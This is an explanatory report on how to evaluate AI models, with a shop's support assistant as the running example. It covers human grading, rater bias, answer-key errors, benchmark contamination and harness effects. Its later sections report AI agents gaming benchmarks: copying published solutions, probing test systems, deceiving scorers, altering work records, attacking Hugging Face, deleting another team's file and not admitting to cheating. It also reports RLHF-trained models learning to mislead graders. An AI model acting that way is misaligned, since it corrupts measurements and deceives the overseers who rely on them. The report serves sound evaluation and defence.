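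The shop first has to decide what to ask. "Is this a good answer?" combines whether the answer is true, whether it follows policy and whether it solves the customer's problem, and employees who weigh these differently will disagree even when they see the same facts. Asking separate questions also shows which ones people find harder to agree on. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people gave 0, 1 or 2 points to each of a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policy. They were unanimous on 90% of answers when judging whether the source documents supported the answer, but on only 56% when judging whether it was correct. On correctness they often split between 1 and 2 points, so a clearer definition of full marks might have settled many of the disagreements.

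Who should grade depends on the question. Lay raters can tell whether a reply is clear and polite, but only someone who knows the returns policy can tell whether the reply follows it. Even expert grades can miss target quality. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which met the expectations set by their accuracy on expert-labelled data. The shop can look for this gap by calling a few customers to ask whether the answers its employees passed solved the problem.

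Specific criteria make graders more consistent. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 people with European business experience wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work. Six models answered the questions and two experts graded each answer, which took more than 4,000 hours. The experts scored five general qualities, such as reasoning and communication, from 1 to 5. They also marked a checklist of five to ten requirements written by the question's author, and ranked the answers by preference. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.29 on the general qualities and 0.52 on the checklist. The shop could likewise replace "Is the answer helpful?" with "Does it give the correct deadline for returns?" However, a checklist only covers what its author thought of.

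Piloting a rubric shows where its wording is unclear. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested and revised their instructions for classifying the contents of research papers over four rounds of five papers each, then trained their coders for three weeks. The coders still matched the lead researchers' answers on only 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Teams that spend much less time preparing their rubric should expect lower agreement.

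Evaluators should settle the remaining choices before anyone sees results, because choices made later can come to favour whichever version the engineers prefer. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions to answer in advance, including how to select the outputs, how large a sample the study needs, what training the graders receive and what they see while they work.

### Blind grading and the number of ratings

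Graders should not know which system wrote an answer. Arnal and colleagues removed the models' names and shuffled the answers, and for 33 questions they added a human expert's answer as though it came from a seventh model. The shop can do the same with answers from the old version, the new version and its own staff. Graders may still recognise the new version if it opens every reply with the same phrase. The shop can check whether graders were blind by asking them to guess the source of each answer and seeing whether they do much better than chance.

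The number of ratings each answer needs depends on how well raters agree. If two raters' scores for the same item have a correlation of ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average rating of k raters and the average of k other raters. *PainterBench* (2026), which uses human ratings of drawings, aims for 0.75 and solves the formula for k, which gives 3(1 − ρ)/ρ, rounded up. In an existing collection of creativity ratings, ρ was 0.39, so five raters would reach the target and eight would reach 0.84. For EuroExec, the formula gives two graders a reliability of about 0.45 on the general qualities and 0.68 on the checklist. Reaching 0.75 would take eight graders for the general qualities and three for the checklist.

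That is the reliability of one answer's grade. An average over many answers is much steadier, and Arnal and colleagues found that a typical sample of 100 questions was enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking at the 1% significance level. This raises the question of whether to spend a fixed budget on more answers or on more ratings of each. Suppose the shop can afford B ratings and collects K ratings for each of N answers, so that N × K = B. If raters are equally strict on the whole, the variance of the average grade is

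σₐ²/N + σᵣ²/(N × K) = (K × σₐ² + σᵣ²) / B

where σₐ² is the variance in quality between answers and σᵣ² is the variance between ratings of one answer. Increasing K only makes this larger, so the shop should grade as many different answers as it can, once each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same result in practice: single ratings of n documents ranked systems more consistently than double ratings of half as many.

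Other studies support collecting more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), comparisons between two models were sometimes more reproducible with as many as 100 ratings per item and correspondingly fewer items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the best number of ratings per item rises when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits, from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. The findings probably conflict because the ratings serve different purposes. Ranking systems by average grade requires only an accurate average, whereas these later studies compare a model's output with people's responses to each item, so an unreliable label on any item distorts the result.

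The shop would therefore collect one rating for most answers when it compares two versions, and three or more per answer when the grades will be the standard for testing a judge model. Some answers always need a second rating so that the shop can measure agreement. Each grader should also rate equal numbers of answers from both versions, so that one strict employee doesn't lower the scores of only one version.

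### Noise and real differences of view

For more than two raters, or for grades on an ordered scale, evaluators often replace kappa with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like a weighted kappa, alpha counts larger disagreements more heavily. The three raters in *Unjamming Deferrals* had an alpha of 0.89 on support from the documents and 0.69 on correctness. Mei and colleagues point out that agreement statistics mix genuine subjectivity with faults such as unclear instructions, so a low alpha alone can't establish why raters disagreed.

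Noise and real disagreement need different remedies. If one employee misreads an order number, the disagreement is noise, and a second look or an average will deal with it. But two employees may read an answer correctly and still disagree about whether the assistant should apologise for a delay the courier caused. Suppose six out of ten employees always approve of such apologies and four never do. The majority label is then always "pass", so the assistant scores 100% even though 40% of the individual judgements were fails. A version that nine out of ten employees approve of would also score 100%, so the shop couldn't tell from the score that it is better.

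One way to tell the two apart is to have graders judge some of the same answers again a few weeks later. Graders who contradict themselves are noisy, while those who repeat their verdicts either hold a stable view or consistently misunderstand the rubric. Asking for their reasons usually shows which. EuroExec offers weaker evidence of the same kind. It reports Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.77 between an expert's preference ranking and the same expert's rubric scores, but only 0.34 between two experts' preference rankings. This suggests that the experts had different standards, though an expert who formed a hasty first impression would also give rankings and scores that agree.

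Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined explain how disagreements between graders were resolved. The most common method was a majority vote (38% of those), followed by averaging (24%) and discussion until the graders agreed (17%). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, warns that majority votes can suppress legitimate dissent and that a single adjudicator can have too much influence. Some evaluators instead discard disputed items, which raises agreement but removes the hard cases, so the final score describes an easier set of questions than the original. The safest approach is to correct plain mistakes, keep every individual rating and report how the graders' ratings differed.

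### What evaluators leave unreported

Readers need to know how a human evaluation was done to assess it, but they seldom do. Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from major computational linguistics conferences, narrowed them to those in which people graded long AI-written texts, and read a sample of 284 from 2024 and 2025. They checked each paper for 20 details of how the evaluation was done. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20.

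| Detail | Share of papers that report it | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities the graders assessed | 98% | What the score means |
| Number of answers graded | 85% | How much random noise to expect |
| Number of graders | 77% | Whether one person's habits drive the result |
| Instructions to graders | About 50% | Whether graders understood the question alike |
| Agreement between graders | 46% | How reliable a single grade is |
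| Payment | 29% | Whether graders had reason to take care |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% | Whether careless grades remain in the data |
| Statistical measures | 9% | Whether a difference could be chance |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% | Whether the study could have detected a real difference |

These figures are generous because the reviewers gave credit for any mention of a detail, but a paper that omits something may still describe careful work. A typical study in the sample had three graders and 170 graded answers. At a pass rate near 80%, the margin of error on one system's score in such a study is about six percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the improvements developers want to detect.

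### Human baselines

A human baseline, in which people do the task themselves, needs the same care. McCaslin and colleagues describe several recurring faults, drawing on Wei and colleagues' review of published baselines. Samples are often too small to give a stable estimate. Evaluators sometimes give people a shortened test to save money, then compare the result with a model's score on the full test. Developers also claim that a model beats the average human without saying which humans they mean.

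In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how human baselines were reported in 101 papers that introduce tests of visual question answering, in which a person or model answers questions about an image. Fifty-two papers had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

They then measured how much such details matter. In the main experiments, people answered 960 two-choice questions under four sets of conditions. Participants who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question were right 66.9% of the time. Accuracy was 81.0% when the question came first and viewing time was unlimited. Thirteen of the 20 models tested beat the first score, but only six beat the second. This range exaggerates the usual problem, because a sensible evaluator would not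 use an 80-millisecond glimpse for a baseline. But even with unlimited viewing, showing the question before the image instead of only afterwards raised accuracy by 5.2 points. On a subset of questions that originally had more options, restoring those options lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points.

The conditions therefore belong in the report along with the score. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Evaluators should also report the time allowed and spent, the tools available, the incentives, and any difference between the human test and the model's. People who are poorly motivated or lack their usual tools produce a low baseline, which makes the model look stronger than it is. For the shop, a fair baseline would give staff the same 300 questions as the assistant, with the same policy documents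 and access to orders, during paid hours. Other employees would grade both sets of replies blind.

A human baseline can also be unfairly high. In EuroExec, experts' answers met the standard for a solved task 92.4% of the time, against 56.9% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. But the experts had written the questions and the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten each question until a smaller model met at most 60% of its checklist, which selects for questions that models find hard. The experts probably have a real advantage, since independent graders ranked their answers first 74% of the time, but an expert seeing a question for the first time would presumably score below 92.4%.

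McCaslin and colleagues accept two main reasons for not collecting a human baseline. It may be too expensive, illegal or dangerous, or it may be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or models already far surpass them. They ask for supporting detail, such as a cost estimate. The evaluator should also offer another point of comparison, such as a stronger model's score or a threshold set by experts, and explain its weaknesses. If the shop can't spare staff for a day, it could use their archived replies to the same questions, but it would have to disclose that those employees could consult colleagues and take an hour over a reply.

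### How fatigue and preference distort grades

Graders tend to take shortcuts in long sessions. The answers in EuroExec averaged about 7,500 words, so reading six of them at 250 words a minute would take three of the five hours that experts spent on each question. Signs of fatigue include less time spent per answer as a session goes on, grades that bunch around one value, and different grades for a repeated answer. Attention checks catch the worst cases. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a study that hid three items in every batch of 30 with an instruction to choose a particular label, and excluded the work of anyone who failed two. Only 6% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' review report any filtering of this kind.

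Attentive graders can also have weak preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. The original choices weren't necessarily random, since participants could no longer see the two answers together. But the result suggests that raters partly construct their reasons after the fact, so a written justification is poor evidence that a grade was sound. Showing raters some pairs again in reverse order is a better test.

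Graders also tend to like agreeable answers. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering responses 9% higher in quality than other responses. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the other participants to say their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

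*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under various instructions, with a simulated user disputing its answers to factual questions. The model's accuracy was 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy first and 59.6% with no special instructions. Yet people who used the more accurate version rated it less respectful and less satisfying. They were discussing policy or drafting emails, so they did not knowingly prefer false answers. Telling the model to flatter them did not raise its ratings above those it received with no special instructions. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) likewise found that ratings rose as responses became more supportive but fell once the flattery was extreme. Human ratings therefore seem to favour moderate agreeableness, which is harder to notice than fawning.

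The shop can check for this bias by comparing how often graders fail correct refusals of a refund with how often they fail correct approvals. If they fail the refusals more often, they are marking answers down for giving bad news. Length needs a similar check. *RSI Arena* (2026) tracks how often the longer answer wins a vote at different length gaps, and reports ratings with and without a correction for style. If a new version's lead disappears after such a correction, graders may have been rewarding its style. But some long answers are better because they contain more, so the correction can also remove credit for real quality.

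### Raters who use AI

Some graders use a chatbot to do the work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written responses from online workers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each reported by 64% of these 44, while 32% had seen very similar responses from several workers. Most excluded the affected responses, but 14% included at least some without special treatment.

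Copying from a model is harder to detect when graders only click "pass" or "fail", because there is no prose to inspect. The damage may also be worse, because graders who copy a judge model's verdicts no longer provide an independent check on it. The judge will appear to agree with people when it is really agreeing with itself. Warning signs include very fast grades and a grader who agrees with the judge far more than with a trusted colleague who graded the same answers.

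That second sign is not proof, because a judge with less random noise than people can agree with each of them better than they agree with one another. In EuroExec, the rankings of a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a tau of 0.47 to 0.51 with those of individual experts, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. Its scores still differed from theirs. It gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 and the worst 2.72, while experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. The shop should therefore compare graders with one another and investigate those whose agreement with the judge is unusually high. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* also describes precautions, including an explicit ban on AI, blocks on known browser agents and a flag for participants who copy the text. Grading on the shop's own premises is more reliable but limits who can take part.

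### Tasks beyond the rater

The most serious failure is when graders cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, because training on their approval then rewards answers that merely look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this. The researchers trained small models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, using rewards that imitated human evaluation. People then graded answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The researchers knew the correct verdicts from untimed human work and extensive unit tests.

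| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, a stand-in for graders' own tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

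Correctness barely improved. The graders kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the later programs. In the first row, they were wrong more than half the time after training, so a majority vote among more such graders could well have been even less accurate. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

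The time limits made the graders weaker than careful experts, and the models are now old. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. Training on feedback increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. As models improve, more of their work will be too difficult for an ordinary grader to check in a few minutes.

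High agreement between graders does not protect against such a shared error. The error can be detected when approval rises but an exact checker, or an expert without a time limit, finds no improvement. To check for it, the shop can also plant answers with known faults among the ones it grades. Suppose employees catch 25 of 30 planted faults in the old version's answers but only 15 of 30 similar ones in the new version's. They now miss half the faults instead of a sixth, so a higher pass rate for the new version could come entirely from mistakes they no longer notice.

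## Choosing and protecting fixed benchmarks

Even careful graders can become stricter or more lenient between releases, so the shop can't tell whether a change in the pass rate comes from the assistant or the graders. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks and scoring rule stay the same. If the shop runs the same 300 questions on every version of its assistant, it can compare this month's version with last year's.

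Using the same questions also reduces random noise. Suppose the old version passes 240 of the 300 questions (80%) and the new one passes 252 (84%). If each version had answered a different random set of 300, the standard error of the difference, meaning its typical random error, would be about 3.1 points, and a gain of 4 points could easily be luck. With the same questions, only those on which the two versions differ matter. If the new version passes 21 that the old one failed and fails 9 that the old one passed, the standard error is

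√(21 + 9 − (21 − 9)²/300) / 300 ≈ 1.8 points

The gain is more than twice that, so it is probably real.

### How to choose a benchmark

The first requirement is that the tasks resemble the work and come in the same proportions. If the assistant passes 90% of delivery questions and 60% of refund questions, it will score 75% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. But if 80% of the shop's customers ask about deliveries and the rest ask about refunds, its pass rate on their questions will be 84%.

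A benchmark also needs headroom, or room for better models to score higher. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the top that they no longer separate models. This can happen fast. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the benchmark's annual contest rose from 24% to 91% in a single year, which ended a contest format that began in 2024.

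Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong and a model answers 99% of the questions correctly. The model will score about 94%, and about five in six of its failures will be correct answers marked wrong. An engineer who tries to fix those failures will make the model worse.

An exact checker is better than a judge model when a rule can settle whether an answer is correct, partly because it will still score the same answer the same way next year. A judge model can score open-ended answers, but it needs testing too, and its provider may change it between runs. Public benchmarks let outsiders inspect the questions and compare published scores, so they are useful for shortlisting models. Private ones are much harder to train on, so the shop should rely on them when deciding whether to release a version.

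### Wrong answers in the key

The usual symptom of a wrong key is that strong models fail a question that weaker ones pass. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this into a systematic search. Item response theory comes from educational testing, and it estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version they use, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

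P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input grows. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, perhaps by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. For any sound question, even a hard one, d should be close to 1.

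If d is 0, the curve slopes downwards and better models match the key less often. This happens when the person who wrote the key made a mistake that weaker models also make. The table shows two invented questions, both with a = 2 and b = 0. The first has a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, and the second has a floor of 0.9 and a ceiling of 0.

| Ability of the model | Chance of matching a correct key | Chance of matching a wrong key |
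|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = −1) | 56% | 79% |
| Average (θ = 0) | 75% | 45% |
| Strong (θ = 1) | 94% | 11% |

Suppose the weak and average models match the key on some question and the strong one doesn't. The rising curve gives that pattern a probability of 2.5% (0.56 × 0.75 × 0.06), while the falling curve gives it 32% (0.79 × 0.45 × 0.89). The pattern is about 13 times more likely under the falling curve, so somebody should check the key.

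Land and Bikel made this comparison for about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. They first estimated the models' abilities from questions on which better models did better. Then they held those abilities fixed and fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. Their indicator is the difference in average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that a fitted curve gives to the observed answers):

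Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A positive value means the falling curve fits better. Among the 200 questions with the highest values, 95% had wrong answer keys. Of the 874 questions with positive values, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. That 3% still amounts to roughly 500 of more than 18,000 questions, so the search finds many of the faults but far from all of them.

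These percentages come from comparison with verdicts by GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. This is a weakness because strong models tend to make the same mistakes. If they all give the same wrong answer to a question, the indicator will flag the correct key as an error, and GPT-5.4 may well confirm it. The method is good for deciding which questions a person should recheck, but it shouldn't be used to change keys without that check.

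Many of the wrong keys came from mechanical rules for building benchmarks. In one case, the key marked as better an answer on Japanese business etiquette that contained a plainly false statement about women's role in meetings. Other wrong keys had been copied from an older benchmark. In a third group of questions, no key was defensible. For example, both options in a geometry question gave the correct angle and differed only in how they set out the working.

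The shop doesn't need 114 models to use the idea. Land and Bikel also ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key, and 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong keys. The shop could give ten strong models its current policy and its 300 questions, then have an employee recheck every question whose key most of them reject. If the returns period has changed from 14 days to 30 since somebody wrote the keys, most of the models should reject the outdated ones.

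Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also reveal that a model has learned the benchmark, because a model that hasn't is less likely to match them. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the incorrect answers in the key 78% of the time, against 38% for other reward models. It may have seen the questions in its very large training set, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this type of benchmark, but its answers alone can't show which.

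### Contaminated questions and faulty tests

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its questions or answers. The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which developers used for over a year as a standard measure of programming ability. It has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, and must write a change to the code. An exact checker runs tests that the model isn't shown, and every test must pass.

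OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were limiting scores. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, although three experts had approved each problem before the benchmark came out.

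Some tests were too narrow. One required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests were too broad. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three faults together and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 kept failing, not to all 500. Still, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, had serious faults. A model that failed those and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the leading models had much less room to improve than the 100% scale suggested.

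That makes the second reason more worrying. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter that its description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about the problems. All three could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

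This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points this exposure added to their scores. The two faults also reinforce each other, because when a test requires something that the question leaves out, a model that has memorised the answer has an advantage over one that only programs well.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix. But a later audit by the company Datacurve found that Claude Opus models got 18% to 25% of their passes on SWE-bench Pro by taking shortcuts rather than solving the problem.

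The shop could contaminate its own benchmark by training the assistant on old conversations that include the 300 questions. To check, it can compare the assistant's scores on old and fresh questions. Suppose a new version passes 91% of the old questions but only 80% of 100 questions from last month. If an earlier version, trained on neither set, passes about 81% of both, the gap is unlikely to be due to harder fresh questions, and somebody should look at the training data.

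### Passing the test without doing the job

Even with sound tests and unseen questions, a passing answer may not be useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this for SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models and decided whether they would accept each one into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

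Maintainers differ in what they accept, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so 34% approval would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still 24 points below the benchmark score on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some failed to fix the reported problem.

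The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is now more than a year old, so the gap may have changed. METR also found signs that approval was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this trend largely disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time.

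OpenAI found faulty tests in most of the problems it audited. In METR's study, maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had turned down an acceptable change. Both findings can be true. A test that could reject a correct solution may not have done so in a particular case, because many of the solutions it rejects are also wrong. Faulty tests matter most for the strongest models, whose solutions are more often right.

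A rising benchmark score is a warning sign if people's opinion of the passing answers does not improve too. For example, the shop's checker may find a correct refund record even though the assistant told the customer that the refund had failed. To catch such errors, employees should regularly grade a few dozen passing answers as well as the failing ones.

### How the set-up changes the score

A benchmark score reflects both the model and the software around it, which evaluators call a harness. The harness presents the task, carries out the model's actions and determines what the model can remember from one step to the next. If two evaluators run the same questions on the same model and get very different scores, the harness is the first thing to compare.

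ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme example. It puts a model into interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure (EconoTimes, 2026).

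The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted harness. On the standard one it scored 70.3%, a figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Changing the harness therefore raised the score by about 30 points, while changing the model raised it by less than 8 on the standard harness. On the adapted harness, the newer model had almost no room to improve on the older one's score.

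*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness with the higher score. That goes a bit too far, since the model still had to solve the puzzles. Both scores are real measurements with different uses. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, while an adapted one better shows what a model can do when engineers have built good software around it. A score without a description of the harness is hard to use for either purpose.

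The shop should test its assistant with the same tools, memory and time limits it will have in use, and record these settings with the score. If an engineer later gives the assistant a longer memory, the shop should rerun the old version with that memory before crediting the new version with any gain in score.

### Agents that cheat

Agents can search the web and run programs, so they have more ways to pass a test without doing the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode measured how often this happens. They gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. Each task requires the agent to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The agents could use the web, where people have published solutions to such exercises.

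The researchers gave every model every task under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating. The second told the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the answer elsewhere. The third listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The researchers audited all 1,518 resulting traces, which are records of everything an agent did, and excluded 23 from the results because one model had mostly stopped without attempting its tasks.

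| Instructions | Passed | Solved honestly | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Told to solve the task legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Told that cheating means failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Between the first two rows, the share of tasks that agents solved honestly rose by 10 points, while the pass rate barely changed. An evaluator who looked only at passes would conclude that the instruction made no difference. Apparently many agents could honestly solve tasks that they had cheated on when nobody told them not to cheat.

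The honest-solve rate can understate ability. Without being told to work legitimately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but Opus solved only 8 honestly and GPT-5.5 solved 15. When told to work legitimately, Opus solved 20 honestly and GPT-5.5 solved 17. Each model tried each task only once under each condition, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could change a result by about four tasks. Chance could therefore explain the gap between 20 and 17, but Opus's rise from 8 to 20 is too large to dismiss.

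The rate can also be wrong in the other direction if the audit misses cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues began with a judge model, which worked well on short traces but missed signs of cheating in traces of more than 100 messages. They then added a program that searched for suspicious patterns. Where the program and the judge disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person reviewed any remaining disagreements. They did not measure the accuracy of the whole procedure on a separate set of traces.

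The benchmark is meant to measure hacking ability, and downloading a solution is no evidence of that. But no rule in the first condition prohibited looking up solutions, so it is fair to object to calling the agents' conduct "cheating". Kouremetis and colleagues define the term broadly, counting failed attempts and any search that names the exercise, whether or not it finds a solution. This helps explain why their rates are so much higher than those in earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the Cybench traces they examined.

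Instructions helped, but not equally against all kinds of cheating. Under the strictest instructions, cases of looking for answers on the web fell from 161 to 25, while cases of looking for them in the test system rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still got at least one pass by cheating. In seven cases across the study, an agent's reasoning mentioned the strictest rule shortly before the agent broke it.

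The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates on its own cybersecurity tasks, which have explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, agents tried to cheat in 7.8% of 475 runs with Claude Mythos Preview and in 14.1% with GPT-5.4, with three other models in between. These are minimum figures, because the institute's automated monitor can miss cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that asking the agents was unreliable, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff therefore review traces by hand before they publish a capability score. Neither study found that more capable models cheated consistently more or less, so a shop can't guess a model's cheating rate from its benchmark scores.

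Newer models differ enormously in how often they cheat on everyday tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of such cheating. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store, so it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

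The tracker shows that the choice of model strongly affects how much auditing a benchmark score needs. If the shop builds its assistant on a model that cheats in half of runs like the tracker's, it should distrust every pass until someone has looked at the trace. Comparing these figures with Dreadnode's can't establish that the leading models have stopped cheating, because the tasks and definitions differ, and a model that detects a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

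Agents can also cheat by attacking systems outside the benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to deceive the benchmark's automated scorer rather than to steal the answers. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their work because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check those records. Evaluators therefore have to protect the records as well as the answer key.

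### Keeping a benchmark useful

The simplest protection is to keep the questions private. Gray Swan does this to keep its questions out of training data, and OpenAI recommends more benchmarks with privately written questions. For questions that must go online, OpenAI suggests password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let developers find the material and remove it from training data. Outsiders can't check the answer key of a private benchmark, but an evaluator can partly make up for this by publishing a few sample questions and letting an independent reviewer see the rest.

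Private questions also become less reliable over time, mainly because engineers keep tuning against them. If forty candidate prompts are equally good but their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will typically be about 4 points above the prompt's true level. The organization should therefore give engineers one set of questions for daily work and reserve a second for release decisions, with access limited to one or two people outside the engineering team.

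Rotating the questions slows this wear. The shop could replace 100 of the 300 questions in its release set every two months, so that each question stays in the set for six months. To keep scores comparable, it also has to run the old version of the assistant on the new set. Suppose the old version scored 82% on the old set, and on the new set it scores 78% while the new version scores 81%. Comparing 82% with 81% would suggest that the assistant had got slightly worse, but on the same questions it has improved by 3 points.

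For agents, restricting access matters as much as keeping the test secret. An agent under test should be able to reach only the tools it needs for the task, with no route to the answers, the scoring program or the stored traces. Evaluators should also instruct it not to cheat, since this takes almost no effort and clearly helps, but Kouremetis and colleagues rightly treat such instructions as a supplement to technical barriers. A barrier can also make the test less realistic. If the shop's assistant will use the web in service, a test with no web access would measure a different assistant, and it would be better to block only pages that contain the answers.

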